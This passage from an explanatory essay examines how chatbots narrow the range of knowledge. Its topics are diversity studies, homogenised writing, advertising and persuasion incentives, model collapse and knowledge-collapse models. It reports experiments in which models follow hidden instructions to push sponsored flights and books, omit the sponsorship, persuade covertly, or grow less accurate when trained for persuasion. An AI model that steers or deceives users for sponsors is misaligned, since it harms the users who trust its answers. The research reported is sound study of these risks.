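| Average model without retrieval | 940 |
| Average model with retrieval | 1,596 |
| GPT-5, the most diverse model | 2,621 |
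| Top 40 Google results | 3,110 |

Diversity mostly rose with each new release, except in the Qwen family. Gemma 3 and GPT-5 brought the largest gains. This counts against the idea that models are steadily getting narrower, but every model was still less diverse than search. GPT-5 was the newest model in the study, so the results don't show whether its successors are as diverse as search.

Search was 18.7% more diverse than GPT-5, which makes GPT-5 about 16% less diverse than search, because the second percentage is relative to the larger number. The University of Copenhagen's press release *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) wrongly said that GPT-5 gave "at least 18.7 per cent less varied information than Google". This small error matters less than the fact that GPT-5 is the best case. The average model without retrieval was less than a third as diverse as search.

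Wright and colleagues call their search baseline weak because it covers only 40 pages per topic and they searched only for the topic's name. They also sampled the range of the web pages less completely than that of the models, so the true gap is probably larger. But the baseline also favours search, since hardly anyone reads 40 pages about the Falklands War. They compare what a population could learn from the top results with what it could learn from chatbots, and a person who reads a single page may well learn less than one who reads a single chatbot answer.

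Retrieval raised the score of the average model by about 70%, presumably because the retrieved pages supply claims that the model would rarely produce on its own. Wright and colleagues warn that this advantage could disappear if AI-generated text came to dominate those pages. That would risk knowledge collapse, a lasting shrinkage of what people know or can find out.

Larger models made less diverse claims than smaller ones. Compared with medium-sized models, small models had about 219 more equally common claims per topic and large models about 186 fewer. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more of their training text and so repeat the same wording and facts when asked about the same topic.

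Some of the extra variety that puts small models ahead may consist of errors, since small models generally know less. Wright and colleagues did not check whether the claims were true, so an invented date counts as a distinct claim. The three chatbots that each invented a different meaning for "PGGB" would score higher than three that all gave the right one.

### Whose account of a country gets through

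Without retrieval, most countries had similar scores, though topics from Ethiopia, Saudi Arabia and Brazil scored higher, which could mean either richer knowledge or more invention. Retrieval raised scores much more for some countries than for others, with the largest gains for the United States, India, Russia, France and China, and for the general topics. Countries with more varied search results tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.73). Wright and colleagues ran their searches from the United States, which may have put material from other countries at a disadvantage.

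They also compared how well the models represent English and local-language Wikipedia articles about a country. For eight countries with an active Wikipedia in the local language, they matched the models' claims with the English and local articles on the same topics and measured the diversity of the matching claims. The English articles were significantly better represented in five of the eight countries, and the local articles in none. American topics were better represented than those of any other country.

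The questions were all in English, so the results apply to the many people who read about other countries in English, but don't show what someone who asks in Portuguese or Korean would get.

### Whether different chatbots give the same answers

A user who distrusts one chatbot can ask another, but this helps only if their answers differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 requests that had no single right answer and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 as the maximum. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

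Some of the overlaps were word for word. Asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both produced phrases such as "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues don't know why models from competing companies converge. They suggest that the companies may use overlapping data, or that text generated by other models may have got into the training data.

The similarity scores are hard to interpret without a standard of comparison. Jiang and colleagues reported scores of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests, but any two descriptions of iPhone cases will resemble each other more than either resembles a poem. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used a fairer comparison, pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs already had a similarity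 above 0.8. The pairs from *Artificial Hivemind* exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains. But neither team collected answers from people, and nobody knows how similar those would have been.

The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time. In a two-dimensional plot, the answers formed two groups, one around time as a river and the other around time as a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the request 50 times with each of 15 newer models and had another model label the 750 answers. The river appeared in 80.5% of them and the weaver in 13.6%, and many other images appeared less often. About one answer in six offered several metaphors to choose from. Among those that gave only one, the variety was equivalent to just 1.86 equally common metaphors, calculated with the formula for Hill-Shannon diversity.

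That is a strong concentration, though not on the two metaphors that Jiang and colleagues named. Time was one of the least varied of the twelve subjects that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so other subjects would have made a weaker example. Since people have compared time to a river for thousands of years, a sample of human answers might also rely heavily on that metaphor.

The method may also explain why Jiang and colleagues found so little variety while Wright and colleagues found it growing. When Wright and colleagues scored their own answers by similarity, most of the increase in variety over time disappeared, along with the effects of retrieval and model size. Two essays about the Berlin Wall remain similar as texts even if one contains several facts that the other lacks.

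### What happens to people's own work

When people write with a chatbot's help, the similarity can pass into their work. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work and found that people who used AI produced more similar work than people who didn't. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the similarity scores in both groups followed a bell curve, a random score from the AI group would be higher than a random score from the other group about 59% of the time.

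The effect was stronger when the task limited what people could sensibly propose than when almost any idea would do. It also appeared outside the laboratory, and there are signs that it may last after people stop using the AI. PsyPost's *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* quotes the two researchers comparing it to fixation, the psychological effect in which seeing examples constrains a person's later ideas. A chatbot can give much the same example to millions of people, rather than the thirty in a classroom.

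These studies concern stories and ideas rather than claims about the world, so they bear on knowledge only indirectly. But they show why everyone could miss the effect. Each person sees only her own work, which may become more creative with AI even as the group's work becomes more alike.

Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, show mathematically why people might accept too much of this. In the simplest version of their model, everyone uses the same unchanging chatbot, and each writer's style settles at

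(1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × chatbot's style,

where λ is the pressure to conform. If λ is 0.4 for everyone, the differences between any two writers shrink by 40%. Writers may choose to conform because standard prose is clear and readers reward it. But each of them ignores the value that her distinctive style has for others, so together they may conform more than is good for them. Thejaswi and colleagues tested the model only in simulations, and it deals with style, not content. A similar argument could apply to readers who each prefer the best-known explanation of Rome's fall, although a group that had heard all three would understand it better.

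### When agreement on true claims is no loss

If the common claims are true and the disappearing ones are false, a narrower range of answers is an improvement. Varied answers about the boiling point of water, for example, would not be useful. Peter and colleagues accept this, noting that training after pretraining should make answers more accurate and less toxic, which may itself reduce variety. They also note that their method can't show whether the topics that became less common deserved to.

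For questions with one right answer, the effect of typicality bias depends on whether raters know that answer. If a misconception were twice as common in the text as the truth, familiarity alone would make it four times as common in the answers at a power of 2. But the formula also includes quality. With β at 0.1, the truth would become as common as the misconception if raters chose it just over 53% of the time when both answers sounded equally familiar. Raters who recognise the misconception can therefore easily outweigh the bias, but if they don't recognise it, preference training does nothing to counter it.

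The objection is much weaker when an answer has room for only some of several true claims. Invasions, economic decline and epidemics may all have contributed to the fall of Rome, so a rater has no reason to mark down an answer for naming any one of them. Since the answers are equally good, the rater's preference depends only on familiarity. A chatbot that nearly always names invasions says nothing false, but its users rarely learn about the epidemics.

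Wright and colleagues counted false claims as well as true ones, so the gap they found between chatbots and search may partly reflect errors on web pages that a good model rightly leaves out. The comparison with Wikipedia is less open to this doubt because it includes only claims that match an encyclopedia article, which excludes most made-up claims. Local articles were still less well represented than English ones in that comparison.

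## How commercial incentives affect what AI systems say

The training methods described so far could lead AI systems to flatter users and crowd out rare claims even without commercial incentives. But providers also need revenue, and most of their users pay nothing. In January 2026, about 95% of ChatGPT's nearly one billion weekly users were on the free tier and OpenAI had not yet made a profit, according to Sims's *ChatGPT is getting ads soon, starting with free users*. The ways providers try to cover their costs can change the content of answers even if nobody intends to mislead users.

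### Training on what an audience likes

A business that uses a chatbot to sell, campaign or entertain earns more when its audience responds well, so it has a reason to train the model on those responses. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tried this with two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty customers, voters or readers with different biographies, each of whom chose between two versions of each text. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second variant, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

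Another model, GPT-4o, compared the texts with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles. The share of Qwen's sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.9% to 1.4% in the first variant and 1.3% in the second. Disinformation in its campaign statements rose from 5.7% to about 7%, and in its social media posts from 1.7% to 4.0% and 4.8% respectively. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description named no material. The models made these errors despite instructions to stay truthful.

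The absolute rates are less alarming than the relative increases in the abstract, which gives a change from 1.7% to 4.8% as a rise of 188.6%. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell from 7.8% to 5.5% in the second variant. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different variants, and deception rose by only 5.7% in the variant with the 6.3% gain. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate even though they won almost no extra customers.

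Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). El and Zou did not repeat this check for the other two tasks.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is a better source of evidence on how persuasion affects accuracy with real audiences. Nearly 77,000 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 models instructed to change their minds. The researchers measured how far opinions moved on a 100-point scale and used a model with web search to check about 467,000 factual claims. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

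The most effective instruction, to offer plenty of facts and evidence, moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. It also made the most persuasive models less accurate. With the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. In another test, a reward model picked the most persuasive of at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. This made open models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

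The number of claims a model made seems to have mattered more for persuasion than whether the claims were false. When the researchers told one model to use made-up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. GPT-4o made over 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to use facts and fewer than ten otherwise, and it may be harder to find 25 true claims that support one side than to find ten.

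Neither team measured the effects of a provider's commercial training. El and Zou used small models and simulated audiences, while Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade people, which chatbots aren't usually asked to do. The closest evidence is Hackenburg and colleagues' comparison of two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. It came out a month before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap in persuasion to OpenAI's later training because they believe the two versions are the same size. But OpenAI keeps the details of that training private, so outsiders can't tell whether revenue influenced it.

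### Advertisements beside the answer

Advertising gives a provider a more direct interest in what users do after reading an answer. Google extended ads to AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and to eleven more countries by December, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By the end of August, the ads were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers. Anthropic has said that it will not put ads in Claude, according to Neowin's *OpenAI starts testing ads in ChatGPT in the U.S*.

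OpenAI promises in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads do not influence answers, that it labels ads and keeps them visually separate, and that advertisers never see users' conversations. Only adults on the Free plan and the cheap Go plan see ads. During the test, OpenAI excluded ads near sensitive subjects such as health and politics, so a user who asked about the history of a famine might not have seen any.

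ChatGPT's ads are becoming harder to ignore. In October, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026) introduced a visual format. Schoon's *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (2026) describes a test of ads that appear while ChatGPT is processing a request. OpenAI also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with users. In most campaigns, advertisers already pay by the click or bid for outcomes such as purchases. OpenAI says its measures of trust have remained strong, but gives no figures.

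Answers could shift even if no advertiser influenced any of them. Suppose a product team compares two versions of a model and finds that users of one click on more ads, because its answers more often end by suggesting something to buy. If the team releases that version, millions of answers will lean towards shopping. This would break OpenAI's promise to optimise answers for what is most helpful to the user, and there is no public evidence that it has happened. But outsiders cannot check which measurements a company used to decide on a release.

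Several experiments show what models do when a company asks them to favour sponsors. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 23 models act as a travel site's assistant. Hidden instructions encouraged the models to prioritise certain airlines but did not require it. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a sponsored one or a similar one at little more than half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models recommended the sponsored flight 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to poorer users.

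The models rarely lied about the flights. Some described the sponsored flight more positively, left out an unfavourable price or didn't mention the sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 left out the sponsorship in 98% of cases.

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiment and found average rates of 47% for ten open models and 53% for two older OpenAI models. These fell to 1% and 0% when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table. Their first attempt gave a misleadingly low rate of 4.7% because the model judging the answers hit its length limit before reaching a verdict. Exact percentages in this field therefore warrant some caution.

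Both teams told the models to favour sponsors, which OpenAI says it doesn't do in ChatGPT. Their results therefore apply less directly to ChatGPT than to the assistants that shops and travel sites build on these models. Still, they show that a few lines of hidden instructions are enough to make most of today's models promote sponsors' products.

Ad selection can introduce its own slant. When several advertisers compete, OpenAI first shows the ad that is most relevant to the conversation. In *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026), a model's relevance scores changed when researchers swapped the advertiser's name. Job ads, for example, scored 2.7 percentage points higher under one platform's name than under another's. The results suggest that prominent advertisers have an advantage in some comparisons, although they didn't pay for it and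 perhaps nobody intended it. The study tested a small Qwen model, not the one that selects ads for ChatGPT.

How much this matters depends on whether people follow the recommendations. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book from a large catalogue. A randomly chosen fifth of the books were sponsored, so people who ignored the promotion would have chosen a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column of the table gives the average share of correct answers when participants tried to name the promoted books. Participants who had noticed no bias were counted as zero.

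| Promotion | Chose a sponsored book | Identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that listed them first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

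Replacing the search engine with a chatbot made little difference unless the chatbot's answers included a sales pitch. When they did, the labels reduced the chatbot's influence by less than six points, and that reduction may be due to chance. OpenAI's current ads are closest to the second row if the company keeps its promises. Keeping the sales pitch out of the answer therefore seems to protect users much better than labeling it.

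### Whose work the answer uses

Providers also have commercial reasons to prefer some sources to others. A contract with a publisher reduces legal risk and gives the provider access to paywalled articles. OpenAI, for example, has signed licensing deals with Axel Springer, the Financial Times and News Corp. Such deals can improve answers, since these publishers employ professional reporters and editors. But a publisher needs lawyers and a large archive to negotiate one, and a local newspaper in a minority language rarely has either. If retrieval favours the licensed publishers, their choices about what to report will shape the answers, even if each publisher is honest.

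The incentive here is clearer than its effect on answers, because contracts and ranking rules are mostly confidential. Even if chatbots were found to cite licensed newspapers more often, the deals might not be the reason, since those newspapers are also larger and better known. A better test would compare how often a chatbot cites the same newspaper before and after its deal, using similar newspapers without deals as a control. If deals narrow the pool of documents that chatbots draw on, they could undo some of the variety that retrieval adds to answers.

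Advertising affects how prominently a provider displays its sources. When a user follows a link to a newspaper, the provider can't show them its next ad. OpenAI tells advertisers that discovery, consideration and decision-making "come together in a single experience" in ChatGPT. A provider that sells ads this way has a reason to make answers so complete that nobody needs to click on a source. A licensing agreement can have the opposite effect if the publisher insists on links.

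An ad can be much more prominent than the source of the answer. Sims describes an early design in which a labelled ad appears below the answer, and a button opens a second chatbot window where the user can ask for more information. The advertiser gets its name on the screen and a chance to answer questions, while the writer of the article used for the answer may get neither.

Answers that don't credit their sources are also harder for readers to judge. Someone who sees that advice about insomnia comes from a mattress company can allow for the company's interest, but not if a summary blends the advice with a hospital's and credits neither. Publishers also lose income when fewer people visit their sites, which may leave less for later models to learn from.

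### Pages written for chatbots to quote

A mattress company that wants to appear in a chatbot's answers can publish pages that chatbots are likely to find and quote, instead of buying an ad. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) compares the incentives around AI with search engine optimisation, the long-established business of writing pages to rank highly in search results. Marketers call the chatbot version generative engine optimisation. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, has advertised a webinar called "AI Cites Your Brand. Now What?"

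An invented example shows how this could bias answers without any false statements. Suppose a kind of back pain usually goes away within six weeks, and 30 of the 100 web pages about it say that waiting is a reasonable option. Then 20 clinics each publish ten accurate pages about the treatments they sell, laid out as questions and answers so that a chatbot can easily quote them. None of these pages mentions waiting, because the clinics earn nothing from patients who wait. The share of pages that mention it falls from 30% to 10%.

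If retrieval picks five pages at random, the chance that none of them mentions waiting rises from 0.7⁵, or about 17%, to 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A chatbot that faithfully summarises those pages will therefore leave out waiting, the cheapest option, in most of its answers. If one clinic deleted its ten pages, the figure would fall only to about 58%.

These clinics put their own names on their pages and have no common plan, unlike the websites in an influence campaign. Some may dislike the result, but a clinic that stopped publishing would lose patients to the other 19 and barely change the answers.

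Real search rankings are not random, and a good index may give less weight to commercial pages. A model may also have been trained on text saying that back pain often passes. The trade in AI visibility shows that sellers are trying to influence answers, but evidence that individual companies succeed wouldn't show how much their combined efforts bias what chatbots say about a subject.

### When competition punishes inaccuracy

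Inaccurate answers can lose a provider customers, which works against all four incentives. A law firm that finds invented cases in its research tool can cancel the contract, and a company choosing between models can test them on thousands of its own questions. Anthropic used Super Bowl commercials to criticise ads in AI conversations, which suggests that it sees trust as a selling point. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads finally leave the US* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in December 2025 that stopped all work on advertising. This would support the argument if he wanted staff to improve the answers instead, but the article gives no reason, and OpenAI confirmed its advertising plans about six weeks later.

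OpenAI's figures of a billion dollars a year in ad revenue and more than a billion weekly users work out to at most about one dollar per user a year. A Go subscription at $8 a month brings in $96 a year, so losing one subscriber costs OpenAI about as much as ads earn from a hundred average users. Slanting answers to sell a little more would probably lose money if subscribers noticed and left.

But most people who see ads don't subscribe. When a free user leaves, OpenAI loses a little advertising income and the chance of a future subscription, but saves the cost of answering her questions. Customers on the more expensive plans, whose departure would cost OpenAI the most, don't see ads. Free users may still benefit from those customers' demands if everyone gets the same model, though providers can give different plans different models and settings.

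Competition also corrects only the errors that customers notice. A programmer learns within seconds that code doesn't run, and a traveller learns at the station that the train doesn't exist. But a patient who pays for back pain treatment and recovers will probably credit the treatment, and she'll never find out what would have happened if she had waited. Economists call such things credence goods, because buyers have to take their quality on trust even after using them. Many chatbot answers about history, health and politics are credence goods too.

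Whether someone notices a slant also depends on which options the answer puts side by side. The comparison table in the experiment by Maier and colleagues worked because it made the choice between a $600 and a $1,300 flight obvious. But a user has to think to ask for such a table, and a table of six treatments won't show that doing nothing was also an option.

In the e-book experiment, only 22% of participants whose chatbot had instructions to persuade them reported any bias, and this fell to 15% when the chatbot also had instructions to hide its intent. Most of those who noticed bias could tell which books the chatbot was promoting. All participants could later exchange their book for a dollar, and the share who kept it did not differ significantly between the groups. When Salvi and colleagues revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points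 in the groups with a persuasive chatbot.

That is a small penalty for a chatbot that more than doubled sales of sponsored books. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so many were probably good choices, and people had little reason to feel cheated. But a reader who never saw a book she would have preferred can't know that she missed it.

Similarly, in the political conversations, the most persuasive models tended to be the least accurate, so inaccuracy evidently didn't reduce their influence much. Competition can even favor a distortion that users enjoy, such as flattery.

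Even a customer who notices a problem needs a better product to switch to. A person who discovers that her chatbot invents court cases can switch to one that invents fewer. If she discovers that it left out a famine, she will probably find the same gap in competitors' answers, because their systems were trained on much the same text. A provider that added the famine would improve its answers, but hardly anyone would know enough to choose it for that reason.

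## How distortions return to human knowledge and later models

Suppose a teacher uses a chatbot to write a worksheet about the country whose famine most answers leave out, and the worksheet leaves it out too. Her pupils learn a history without the famine. She also puts the worksheet online, where a provider's crawler collects it as training text. The next model then has a slightly poorer record to learn from.

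Distortions return through two feedback loops. Models learn from text that earlier models wrote, and people who rely on AI may learn less and add less to the record that others use.

### Copying a bell curve 100 times

Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and then of quality, when developers train each new model on the output of earlier ones. For example, suppose a bell curve describes how accounts of a subject vary, with common claims near the centre and rare ones in the tails. A first model is trained on 100 accounts drawn from the curve and estimates its centre and its variance (the average squared distance from the centre). It then produces 100 new accounts, a second model is trained only on those, and so on.

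Suppose each model uses maximum likelihood, which means choosing the curve that makes the observed draws most probable. Its estimate of the variance is then the average squared distance of the draws from their own mean. Draws lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true centre, so the estimate is on average 1% too low. After 100 generations, the expected variance is

(1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

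of the original. A typical run ends even lower, at about 13%, because a few runs with unusually wide curves pull the average up. Correcting the 1% bias would raise the typical result only to about 36%.

The centre also shifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation, because errors carry over from each model to the next. If it moves that far to the right while the variance falls to 37% of its original value, claims two original standard deviations to the right of the original centre stay about as common. Claims equally far to the left fall from 2.3% of accounts to about two in a million, through chance alone and without any rater preferring the common claims.

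The result changes a great deal if the models are trained on more data or if some of the original data is kept in training. The table repeats the calculation with other training data.

| What each generation learns from | Expected variance after 100 generations |
|---|---|
| 100 draws from the previous model | 37% |
| 99 draws from the previous model and 1 new real one | 68% |
| 90 draws from the previous model and 10 new real ones | 95% |
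| The 100 original draws and everything models have produced since | 98% |
| 10,000 draws from the previous model | 99% |

Larger samples slow the decline in variance but don't stop it while the copying continues. If some real data is included, the variance levels off. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) similarly argues that larger samples don't solve the problem if synthetic data (data that a model produced) replaces all the real data, but that keeping even 1% real data changes the outcome qualitatively.

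### How likely model collapse is in practice

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" in a 2023 preprint and published an article in *Nature*, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, in 2024. They trained each generation of a small language model on text produced by the previous generation. Peterson reproduces an example in which every generation continued the same passage about medieval church towers. The original model wrote about revival architecture, with some muddled dates. The ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when rare content disappears, from late collapse, when the output becomes narrow and no longer resembles the original data.

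Old text remains available when a new model comes out. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser and colleagues added synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it, and found that this avoided collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) similarly summarizes the research as showing that collapse is inevitable when models train on synthetic data alone, but that a high enough proportion of real data keeps them stable.

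Researchers still disagree about how much synthetic training data is too much. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026), which covers the type of model used in many image generators, lists studies in which small amounts of synthetic data did serious harm, others in which researchers limited or avoided the damage, and some in which careful use of synthetic data could help. In a simulation in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), output drifted steadily away from the original when 10% of each round's data was fresh, and stayed stable when 90% was. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) adds that stability also depends on how good the first model was and how the training set grows.

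Some of these results conflict less than they seem to, because researchers define collapse differently. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) first describes collapse as a decline that continues until a model is useless, but its analysis counts a model as collapsed if its errors are significantly larger than they would be if it were trained on the same amount of natural data. A model can be stable and still count as collapsed under the second definition. Total collapse looks unlikely while providers keep copies of older human text. A lasting loss of some quality and rare content is more plausible, but outsiders can't estimate its size without knowing how much synthetic text is in the training data.

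Old copies also cannot help with events that happen after they were made. If a famine happens in 2030 and most accounts of it come from chatbots, an archive from 2020 will contain nothing about it. Nor can old copies help with subjects that human writers never covered well. *Position* (2026) argues that languages with little written material could suffer first. AI lets people produce text almost for free, so the amount of AI text in a language may depend on how many people speak it, while the amount of human text depends on their wealth. Poorer communities would then have a higher proportion of synthetic text. This is a conjecture, and *Position* concedes that large languages could initially do worse if AI text spreads evenly.

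Retrieval shortens the feedback loop because a chatbot can quote a page the day after another chatbot wrote it. *RAG Collapse* (2026) simulated a model that retrieved documents it had written, and its answers collapsed. The paper also describes a film critic who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes the article herself. Software that detects AI text would not flag the article, even though the model chose the films. Critics could also repeat the same choices if they all relied on Google's top results, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

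### When cheap answers narrow what people look for

Unlike models, people can choose what they learn from. Peterson asked whether this would protect them from knowledge collapse, which he defines as a progressive narrowing of both the information available to people and what they think is available and useful. If everyone considers an archive too much trouble to visit, what they think is useful has narrowed, even if every document survives.

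In Peterson's model, 25 people decide in each round whether to do traditional research, use a cheaper AI or do neither. Research gives them a sample from the full range of knowledge, which the model represents as a curve with long tails. The AI gives them a sample only from within 0.75 standard deviations of the curve's centre. The 100 most recent samples make up public knowledge. People earn more if their sample moves public knowledge closer to the truth, so samples from neglected tails become valuable. They learn from earlier rounds which source earns them more.

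In the default version of the 2024 preprint, these rewards did not fully protect public knowledge. Its distance from the truth, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.09 when the AI cost as much as research. The distance rose to 0.22 when the AI was 20% cheaper and to 0.40 when it was half the price. (The preprint describes the last figure as 3.2 times the first, but it is more than four times as large.)

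The size of the effect depends heavily on the cutoff. A cutoff of 0.75 standard deviations removes over 40% of the curve, but at two standard deviations the effect was minimal. Nobody knows which cutoff would fit real chatbots, and the diversity scores of current models don't translate into a cutoff.

The default version also replaces the population every ten rounds, and each new generation assumes that the public knowledge it inherits is all there is. Without this turnover, people still lost some of the tails, but the loss did not grow over time. A continuing decline therefore required both cheap AI and newcomers who didn't know anything was missing, like pupils who have never heard of the famine and so have no reason to look for it.

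### How private effort builds public knowledge

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, use the term for a more drastic outcome, in which a community's usable general knowledge eventually disappears. Their working paper has not been peer reviewed, and it contains a mathematical model but no new data.

The model separates two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge is useful to everyone in a field, such as how a disease develops. Personal knowledge concerns one case, such as a particular patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. In the simplest version of the model,

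chance of success = G(X) × G(Y),

where X is the precision of general knowledge and Y the precision of personal knowledge. The function G converts precision into the chance that a judgment is close enough to the truth.

A doctor who works through a difficult case learns about her patient, and also produces a little knowledge about the disease that other doctors can use. The model treats these as a private signal and a public signal from the same effort. An AI that advises on individual patients supplies only the private part:

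Y = prior precision + precision from effort + precision from AI.

The better the AI's advice, the less the doctor gains from her own effort, so she puts in less. It's reasonable for her to do so, since her patients do at least as well for now and she saves time. But she doesn't consider the colleagues who would have learned from her work.

The community needs that work because general knowledge goes out of date as diseases and treatments change. From one period to the next,

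1/Xₙₑₓₜ = 1/(X + new contributions) + drift,

where the drift measures how much the world has changed. New contributions depend on how hard people work and on how many of them share what they learn. If contributions fall, X falls. That makes effort even less rewarding, because a detailed list of symptoms is of little use to someone who doesn't understand the disease.

### The tipping point

Whether the decline stops depends on the elasticity of effort, ε, which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its reward falls by 1%. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar find that collapse can become a trap only when ε is above 4.

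The threshold of 4 comes from comparing how much knowledge drift removes with how much people contribute when X is close to zero. Drift removes an amount proportional to X² in each period. The reward for effort is proportional to G(X), which behaves like √X near zero, so effort is proportional to X^(ε/2). If ε is above 4, effort shrinks faster than X² as X falls, so people contribute less than drift removes and a small stock of knowledge shrinks to zero. If ε is below 4, they contribute more than drift removes and the stock recovers.

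An elasticity of 4 is a strong reaction. If the reward fell by 10%, people would cut their effort by about a third.

When ε is above 4 and the AI isn't too accurate, a community's general knowledge settles at a high level if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise falls to zero. As the AI becomes more accurate, the high level falls and the tipping point rises until they meet. Beyond that accuracy, general knowledge disappears however much the community had at the start. When ε is below 4, more accurate AI still reduces general knowledge, but there is no tipping point.

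### Why more accurate AI can lower welfare

Suppose doctors get the general part of a decision right 90% of the time and the personal part right 60% of the time, so that 54% of treatments succeed. An AI raises accuracy on the personal part to 95%, and success rises to about 86%. If doctors then learn so much less that their accuracy on the general part eventually drops to 50%, success falls to about 48%, lower than before the AI. These figures are invented, and they leave out the effort that doctors save, which is a benefit in the model.

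Under a mild technical assumption, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that long-run welfare rises with the AI's accuracy up to some point and then falls. Once advice is good, further accuracy adds little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage because less of that knowledge remains. The result may not be specific to this model. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes work by Baumann and colleagues that uses a differently built model, in which welfare can also fall below its pre-AI level.

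Because welfare peaks at a certain level of AI accuracy, the proposed policy is for a regulator to have noise added to AI recommendations to keep their accuracy at the best long-run level. If a community has already lost too much general knowledge, a temporary moratorium would come first, so that people have to rely on their own learning until that knowledge recovers. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) says that this two-phase policy is in general necessary, but the paper itself says that a community with enough general knowledge can skip the moratorium. A moratorium also won't restore general knowledge that has fallen below even the tipping point that would apply without AI.

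The cap would be hard to set safely. In a very large community, the best accuracy approaches a fraction ε/(1 + ε) of the accuracy at which collapse becomes inevitable. Collapse is a trap only when ε is above 4, and the fraction is then more than 80%. A regulator who slightly misjudged the limit could cause the collapse that the cap was meant to prevent. In the model, better sharing of what people learn is a safer option, because it always raises welfare and makes collapse less likely.

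### Fast global systems and local ones

Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, study a problem that arises even if everyone keeps contributing. In their model, each person starts with one equally reliable piece of information and then repeatedly averages her opinion with those of people she knows. An AI publishes a weighted average of everyone's opinions, which people partly adopt and which changes by the rule

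new output = ρ × old output + (1 − ρ) × current average opinion.

A high ρ means that the AI updates slowly. Ideally, everyone's initial information would have equal weight in the consensus that eventually forms.

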